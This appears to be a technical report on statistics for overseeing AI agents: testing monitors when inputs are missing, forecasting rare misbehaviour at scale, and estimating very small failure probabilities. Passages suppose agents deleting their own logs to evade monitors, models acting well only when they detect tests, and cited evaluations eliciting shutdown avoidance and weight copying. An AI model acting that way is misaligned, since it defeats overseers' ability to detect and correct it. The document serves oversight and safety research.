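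The proof requires gaps to occur completely at random, which is the least likely pattern when an agent can edit its own logs. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) relies on the same assumption, although its methods also kept their coverage in simulations with other kinds of gaps. Fan, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, claim a guarantee for gaps of any kind. Their method fills the gaps in the calibration set with several plausible values, hides the inputs that are missing from the new run, and reweights the results. In practice, the guarantee presumably depends on how realistic the filled-in values are, which the recorded data can't fully test.

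*Beyond Imputation* (2026) points out that guaranteeing coverage for every pattern can also make the ranges too wide to use. A weaker goal is to guarantee coverage for each missing input separately. With four inputs, that means checking four groups of runs instead of 16 patterns.

When bad runs are rare, a monitor can be right almost every time by calling every run clean, so high coverage means little, even if it is measured for each pattern of missing inputs. The overseer needs to measure coverage separately among bad runs, which amounts to measuring sensitivity.

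### Monitors that read text

The proofs and experiments above concern tables of numbers, many of them simulated or medical. When a language model reads a transcript, there are no columns to fill in, and how the model responds to a gap depends largely on its instructions.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses separate monitors for actions, the chain of thought, and both together. In one task, the monitor decides whether an agent relied on the user's guess. The prompt for the action-only monitor includes an instruction to answer "B", the negative verdict, if the agent didn't explicitly mention the guess. If an overseer gave the same instruction to a monitor whose transcript was missing the agent's reasoning, the gap would lead to a negative verdict, just as filling in a missing score with 0 does. Allowing a third answer, that the record is insufficient,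 would avoid this.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines the value of a chain of thought as how much more accurate an ideal monitor with the chain of thought is than an ideal monitor with only the prompt. Like the earlier test of each signal, this definition compares monitors built for different inputs. It doesn't measure how a monitor built for two inputs behaves when one is missing, so the overseer has to test that directly.

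### Testing a monitor with inputs removed

The test requires complete runs with labels from an independent source, and a list of the gaps that occur in deployment.

1. Count how often each pattern of gaps occurs, and separate the patterns by cause where the log allows it.
2. For each complete test run, find a deployment run of similar length and task type, and copy its gaps. If uploads fail on long runs, this removes inputs mainly from long test runs.
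3. Replace some inputs with the noisy versions that the monitor receives in use, such as summaries in place of full reasoning.
4. Score the altered runs with the deployed monitor, using its current filling method and threshold.
5. Report the false positive rate, sensitivity and calibration for each pattern, with the number of runs behind each figure.
6. Set new thresholds on a separate set of runs, and repeat the test.

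With its original settings, the two-score monitor would produce this report.

| Inputs | False positive rate | Sensitivity | Actual share of bad runs where the monitor states 1.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores intact | 1% | 69% | 1.3% |
| One score missing, filled with 0 | 0.05% | 10% | 8.9% |
| One score noisy | 5% | 64% | 0.4% |

If 70% of runs were intact, 20% lacked a score and 10% had a noisy one, the overall false positive rate would be 1.2%. An overseer who checked only that figure would probably conclude the monitor was working normally.

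Removing inputs artificially lets the overseer test every pattern of missing inputs on all 400 labelled bad runs, instead of the eight that happened to have that pattern. A sensitivity of 37% then has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. This assumes that runs which lose an input are otherwise like the complete runs in the test. To see how much that assumption matters, the overseer can remove inputs from bad runs more often than from clean ones, and can also check the monitor on labelled runs with real gaps. A large difference in the monitor's performance between real and artificial gaps would suggest that the lost inputs were unusual, perhaps because an agent removed them.

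## Forecasting rare behaviour in wider or later use

A company that plans to give its agent to many more users has to forecast behaviour that its tests may never have shown. Tests usually cover hundreds or thousands of runs, while the hypothetical deployment has a million a month. Even if the agent and the kinds of users stay the same, that many runs can produce failures too rare to have appeared in the tests.

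### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 independent test runs without an unauthorised action. If the true rate per run were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the test can't rule out lower rates with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.3%, a month of 1,000,000 runs would contain about 3,000 unauthorised actions.

The general limit is −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, the same formula as for unflagged runs in which reviewers find nothing. To show in this way that the deployment averages no more than one unauthorised action a month, the company would need three million clean test runs.

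The limit is higher if the runs aren't independent or the test can miss failures. If the 1,000 runs were 50 tasks repeated 20 times, and the task determined the outcome, they would count as only 50 independent runs and the limit would be about 6%. If the company's checks caught only 80% of unauthorised actions, the limit for 1,000 independent runs would be 0.37%.

Asking a model the same question many times can reveal failures that a single answer doesn't. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely token. When it chose tokens with some randomness and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.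 But the higher figures depend heavily on the automatic judge that labelled the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if every answer were safe.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A test query that produces a safe answer may still have had some chance of producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these chances to forecast, in four steps, what will happen with many more queries.

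1. Measure each test query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's output shows the target behaviour when someone submits that query.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of test queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n should reach, ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

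The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent values follows one of three families of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel family, log S is close to a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect elicitation scores to belong to this family because of a loose analogy with how language models improve during training, but the line's fit to much of their data is a better argument for using it.

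The conversion in the second step also keeps forecasts between 0 and 1, which a straight line through log p would not do.

### A small extrapolation

Suppose the company tests its agent on 1,000 tasks, and the target behaviour is a particular tool call that opens the password file. The developer can calculate the probability of this call from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for it to happen. The elicitation probability is 0.01% for the riskiest task and 0.0001% for the tenth riskiest. One task in 1,000 should therefore reach 0.01%, and one in 100 should reach 0.0001%. To keep the arithmetic simple, the line here goes through these two points instead of being fitted to the ten riskiest tasks.

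| Number of tasks | Score of the riskiest task | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 10^−6, or 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 10^−4, or 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 10^−2.67, or 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 10^−1.78, or 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 10^−1.19, or 6.5% |

Each tenfold increase in tasks raises the score by about 0.41, which shrinks the exponent by a third. Extrapolating log p in a straight line would have given a probability of 1 at 100,000 tasks and 100 at a million, which is impossible.

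Adding up the probabilities along the curve gives about 1.3 expected cases in a million tasks, and roughly a three in four chance of at least one. The zero-failure bound from 1,000 clean runs allowed for up to 3,000 cases. The forecast is much lower because it uses the measured probabilities and assumes the line continues. More than 90% of the expected cases come from tasks riskier than the one-in-1,000 level, where the company has almost no data.

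The result is sensitive to a few test tasks. If the riskiest test task had an elicitation probability of 0.004% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for the riskiest of a million tasks would fall from 6.5% to 1.8%. If the probability were 0.025%, the forecast would rise to 17%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. For misuse, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and the target was usually a particular sentence of instructions or a keyword in it. For misaligned actions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts. Some answers involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's weights elsewhere.

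The comparison method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which amounts to assuming that −log p is log-normal. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast quantity | Extreme-value method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
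| Misuse: chance of at least one target output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The log-normal fit does worst at forecasting how many queries exceed a threshold, because its shape depends mostly on ordinary queries. It also underestimated the highest misuse probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a company deciding whether to release a model.

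An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but many of the probabilities were so small that both the forecast and the true value would mean practically no risk. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the research, reports that 86% of misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts of the highest misuse probability were that close. For misaligned actions, the summary gives an average error of 0.05 in the probability itself, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, on questions where no test query had reached 50%, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

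The experiments covered increases of up to about three orders of magnitude, for example from 100 queries to 90,000. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line twice as far. The models date from 2024, and most tests measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the elicitation probability was the share of sampled answers that contained a keyword anywhere. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

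### Two ways to estimate very small probabilities

A developer can't calculate the probability of a broad behaviour, such as giving any useful instructions for a weapon, because too many different outputs would count. Measuring a one-in-a-million behaviour to within about 10% by ordinary sampling would take around 100 million outputs.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) compared two kinds of shortcut. One of them, importance sampling, draws from an altered source that produces the behaviour more often. It weights each sample by its probability under the real source divided by its probability under the altered one. An overseer can use inclusion probabilities to weight reviewed runs in a similar way. If an altered model misbehaves in 10% of its outputs, and each of those outputs is 10,000 times less likely under the real model, the estimated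 rate of misbehaviour for the real model is 1 in 100,000.

Among 1,000 outputs, about 100 will be bad, each with a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or one in 100,000. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate, and ordinary sampling would need around 10 million outputs to match that. But the estimate will usually omit any kind of failure that the altered model almost never produces, and it will still look precise.

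Activation extrapolation can estimate how often a model will fail without finding any failures. The main version splits each input's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, combines every first part with every second part, and counts how many combinations would produce the target output. With 65,536 inputs, this gives over four billion combinations. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is stronger than being uncorrelated. If an extreme value in one part makes an extreme value in the other less likely, the estimate will be too high.

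Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on transformers with one to four layers. They estimated the probability that a model would output a particular token when given inputs made of randomly chosen tokens. The true probabilities, which they measured on a sample of over four billion inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the network 65,536 times. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

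Activation extrapolation could still be useful where failures are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, but we can easily estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random.

### Newer methods and their efficiency claims

The methods from 2026 mostly deal with whole answers instead of single tokens. Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's answers to one query. They sample from an altered version of the model, made by adding a vector to the activations that makes harmful answers more likely. Altering the model this way requires access to the weights. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

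That claim was tested against 10,000 ordinary samples per query, and the comparison left out queries for which none of those samples contained a harmful answer. A harmful answer with a probability of one in 10,000 would be absent from 10,000 samples 37% of the time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about much smaller probabilities, and some of the reported estimates are as low as five in a trillion.

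In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri mix the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that has lost most of its tendency to refuse. They measure how often various mixtures comply with a harmful request, then extend the trend to the original model. If a mixture with 60% of the original complied 10% of the time, and one with 80% complied 1% of the time, they would forecast 0.1% for the original. This assumes that the logarithm of the compliance rate changes linearly with the original model's share of the mixture. They observed this pattern, but it may not hold elsewhere.

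The claim of 30 times fewer samples is about ranking requests. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model had refused 100 times and tested how well each method picked out those with at least one compliant answer in 100,000. Overestimating every probability tenfold would not change a method's score. Pernice and Aranguri also report that their method beat importance sampling, but they drew the importance samples directly from the altered model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used to bring that model closer to the original.

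Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. Their method starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals to copy some of those that seem to be heading for failure and drop some of the others. If 10 of 100 partial answers look risky, for example, the method might continue with 50 risky and 50 ordinary ones, weighting each risky one at 0.1/50 = 0.002 and each ordinary one at 0.9/50 = 0.018. If five risky answers and no ordinary ones then fail, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.002, or 1%. The estimate is right on average however the method picks out risky answers, but picking them out poorly makes it less precise. Liu, Didier and colleagues use the model's activations to pick them out.

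Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, cut a finished text at some point and have the model write a new ending. They accept or reject the change using a rule that favours extreme texts, and correct for this bias in a later calculation. They used a model with about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, and looked for texts that were very hard to read. According to the paper's lay summary, 8 million generated texts were enough to study some texts with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion.

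No one could check that frequency by ordinary sampling. Doubling the length of the process changed some of the most extreme estimates by roughly their own size, so these estimates are probably reliable only to the nearest power of ten. Many of the "hardest" texts were also just one syllable repeated, because the readability formula scores long words as harder to read.

| Method | Main assumption | Basis of the efficiency claim |
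|---|---|---|
| Activation extrapolation, Wu and Hilton | Two parts of the activations are independent | Single tokens from models with one to four layers |
| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues | The altered model produces every important kind of failure | 10,000 ordinary samples per query |
| Mixed models, Pernice and Aranguri | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line | Ranking of harmful requests to one small model |
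| Copying risky partial answers, Liu, Didier and colleagues | Activations show early which answers are heading for failure (needed only for efficiency) | Safety tests on small and large models, compared with ordinary sampling |
| Rewriting endings, Dorman and colleagues | The process runs long enough, and its score rises smoothly towards the behaviour | Equal numbers of generated tokens, on one very small model |

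Copying risky partial answers looks like the safest choice for a developer with access to the weights, because a bad guess about which answers are risky doesn't bias the result. None of these experiments covers a long agent run with many tool calls, where a small probability at each step can add up over hundreds of steps.

### When deployment differs from the test

All of these methods estimate behaviour on the queries or tasks that someone chose to test. Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they don't study what happens when this is false.

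The mix of users may change, and with it the mix of tasks. Suppose 90% of runs are coding tasks, of which 0.05% are bad, and 10% are administrative tasks, of which 0.55% are bad. The overall rate is 0.1%. If administrative tasks grow to half of all runs, the overall rate triples to 0.3%, even though the agent behaves the same way on each kind of task. An overseer who knows the new mix can calculate the new rate in advance, unless the mix includes a kind of task that was missing from the test.

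Small changes in wording can matter as much as changes in the task. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest wording. A forecast should therefore draw on many phrasings of each request.

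Angell and colleagues also used some of the reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the rest. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy. They divided the 7,725 versions at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both groups, and the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first.

A new version of the model requires a new forecast. If the old version misbehaved in 0.1% of runs and its replacement does not misbehave in a test of 1,000 runs, that is weak evidence that the replacement is better, because an unchanged model would pass the test 37% of the time. Running both versions on the tasks where the old one had its highest elicitation probabilities would be more informative, although the new version may have different weaknesses.

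Adaptive misuse invalidates the forecast more directly, because attackers search for queries that work and then repeat them. In the worked extrapolation, the riskiest of a million tasks had an elicitation probability of 6.5%. A user who found that task and submitted it 100 times would cause 6.5 unauthorised actions on average, five times the forecast for all million tasks. Where misuse is likely, the company should plan around the highest elicitation probability instead of the average.

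Forecasting is hardest for a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Suppose an agent takes unauthorised actions in 0.1% of the runs it treats as real and in none that it treats as tests, and that it detects 90% of tests. Its test rate will be 0.01%, a tenth of its rate in use. More test runs would make the estimate of the test rate more precise, but that rate would still be a tenth of the rate in use. Extreme-value forecasts and importance sampling have the same problem because both start from the test prompts.

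Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a range of inputs broad enough to include anything the model might receive in deployment. Their experiments cover single tokens from tiny models, so they don't show whether this would work. A more practical check is to compare the rate of the behaviour in tests with the rate in a random sample of real runs. A large gap could mean that the model distinguishes tests from real use or that the test tasks are unrealistic, and either would make the forecast unreliable. Jones and colleagues also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and updating the forecast, which would catch gradual changes in how people use the model.

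### Trends when coverage changes

Forecasts of later behaviour often start from a trend in past cases, which can mislead if logging improved over the same period. Suppose a system has a million runs each month. The overseer detects 400 unauthorised actions in a month when the log covers 40% of runs, and 720 in a later month when it covers 90%. Detected cases have risen by 80%, but if the recorded runs are representative, the estimated totals are 400/0.4 = 1,000 and 720/0.9 = 800, a fall of 20%. The difference of 200 has a standard error of about 58 from sampling, so the fall is probably not due to chance.

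This result could still be an artefact of the logging. If missing runs are δ times as likely to be bad as recorded ones, the totals are 400 + 600δ in the first month and 720 + 80δ in the second.

| Risk of missing runs, compared with recorded ones | First month | Later month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as high in both months | 700 | 760 | Up 9% |
| The same in both months | 1,000 | 800 | Down 20% |
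| Twice as high in both months | 1,600 | 880 | Down 45% |
| The same at first, 3.5 times as high later | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |

The trend reverses when δ is below about 0.62, which could easily happen if the company logged its riskiest settings first. The last row is also plausible, because the runs missing from an otherwise thorough log may be the ones where agents interfered with it.

Comparing only the settings that were already logged in the first month avoids most of this uncertainty. If those settings had 400 cases in the first month and 320 in the later one, behaviour there has improved, whatever happened elsewhere. The overseer should also run the old logging rule alongside the new one for a month to see how many extra cases come from the change in logging. The overseer should do the same when introducing a new monitor, since a more sensitive monitor also detects more cases.

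Two months are too few to support a forecast of a further 20% fall. Anyone forecasting from such a series should also say whether they are predicting actual or detected cases. With 800 actual cases a month, increasing coverage from 90% to 100% would raise detected cases from 720 to 800 without any change in behaviour.

### Scoring forecasts when some outcomes stay unknown

An overseer can improve its forecasts only by checking them against what happened, but with a partial record it will never learn some outcomes. Before the forecast period begins, it should write down the behaviour, the set of runs, the dates and the evidence it will use to judge each outcome. Otherwise it may be tempted to decide afterwards that an unclear case didn't count.

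Unknown outcomes should never count as clean. If half of the unauthorised actions leave no record, counting those cases as clean rewards a forecaster for predicting half the true rate. For unread runs, reviewing a weighted random sample avoids this problem.

When records are lost, the overseer can work out how many of the missing runs would have to be bad to change the ranking of two forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a bad run and 0 for a clean one. Suppose one forecaster gives every run a 0.1% chance of being bad and another gives every run 1%. The forecaster closer to the true rate scores better, so the second wins only if the rate is above 0.55%. If there are 950,000 recorded runs, 950 of them bad, and 50,000 lost runs, then more than 4,550 of the lost runs, or about 9%, would have to be bad. The overseer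 can rank the first forecaster higher unless a rate that high is credible, in which case the overseer should leave the ranking open.

The choice of scoring rule matters when probabilities are tiny. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score is proper, but it hardly distinguishes a forecast of one in a billion from one of one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton used a rule that depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

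loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true values, which an overseer wouldn't know.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a family of proper scoring rules that give an estimate of zero a large but finite loss. One setting controls how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. In tests on the same kind of small model, the paper's own method was usually better when both errors counted about equally, but activation extrapolation could do better when underestimates counted for much more, because it tends to overestimate. A company should therefore decide how heavily to weight underestimates relative to overestimates before it sees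 any results.

These rules compare an estimate with a known true probability, so they suit experiments but not a live deployment, where the true probability is unknown and each run just turns out bad or clean. The overseer can instead compare how probable the observed count was under each forecast. If one forecaster expects 1.3 detected cases a month and another expects 13, a month with none has a probability of 27% under the first forecast and about two in a million under the second, so one such month is enough to prefer the first. Under a forecast of 0.13, the probability would be 88%, and it would take about four months without a detected case to favour 0.13 over 1.3 by a factor of 100. These calculations assume that cases occur independently, so one incident involving hundreds of agents should count as a single event.

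Some forecasts concern quantities that even a complete log doesn't contain. Users normally submit a query once, so the log shows one outcome but not the query's elicitation probability. To score a forecast of the highest elicitation probability, the developer would have to take a random sample of real queries, run each many times in an isolated copy of the system, and compare the results with what the forecast implies for a sample of that size.
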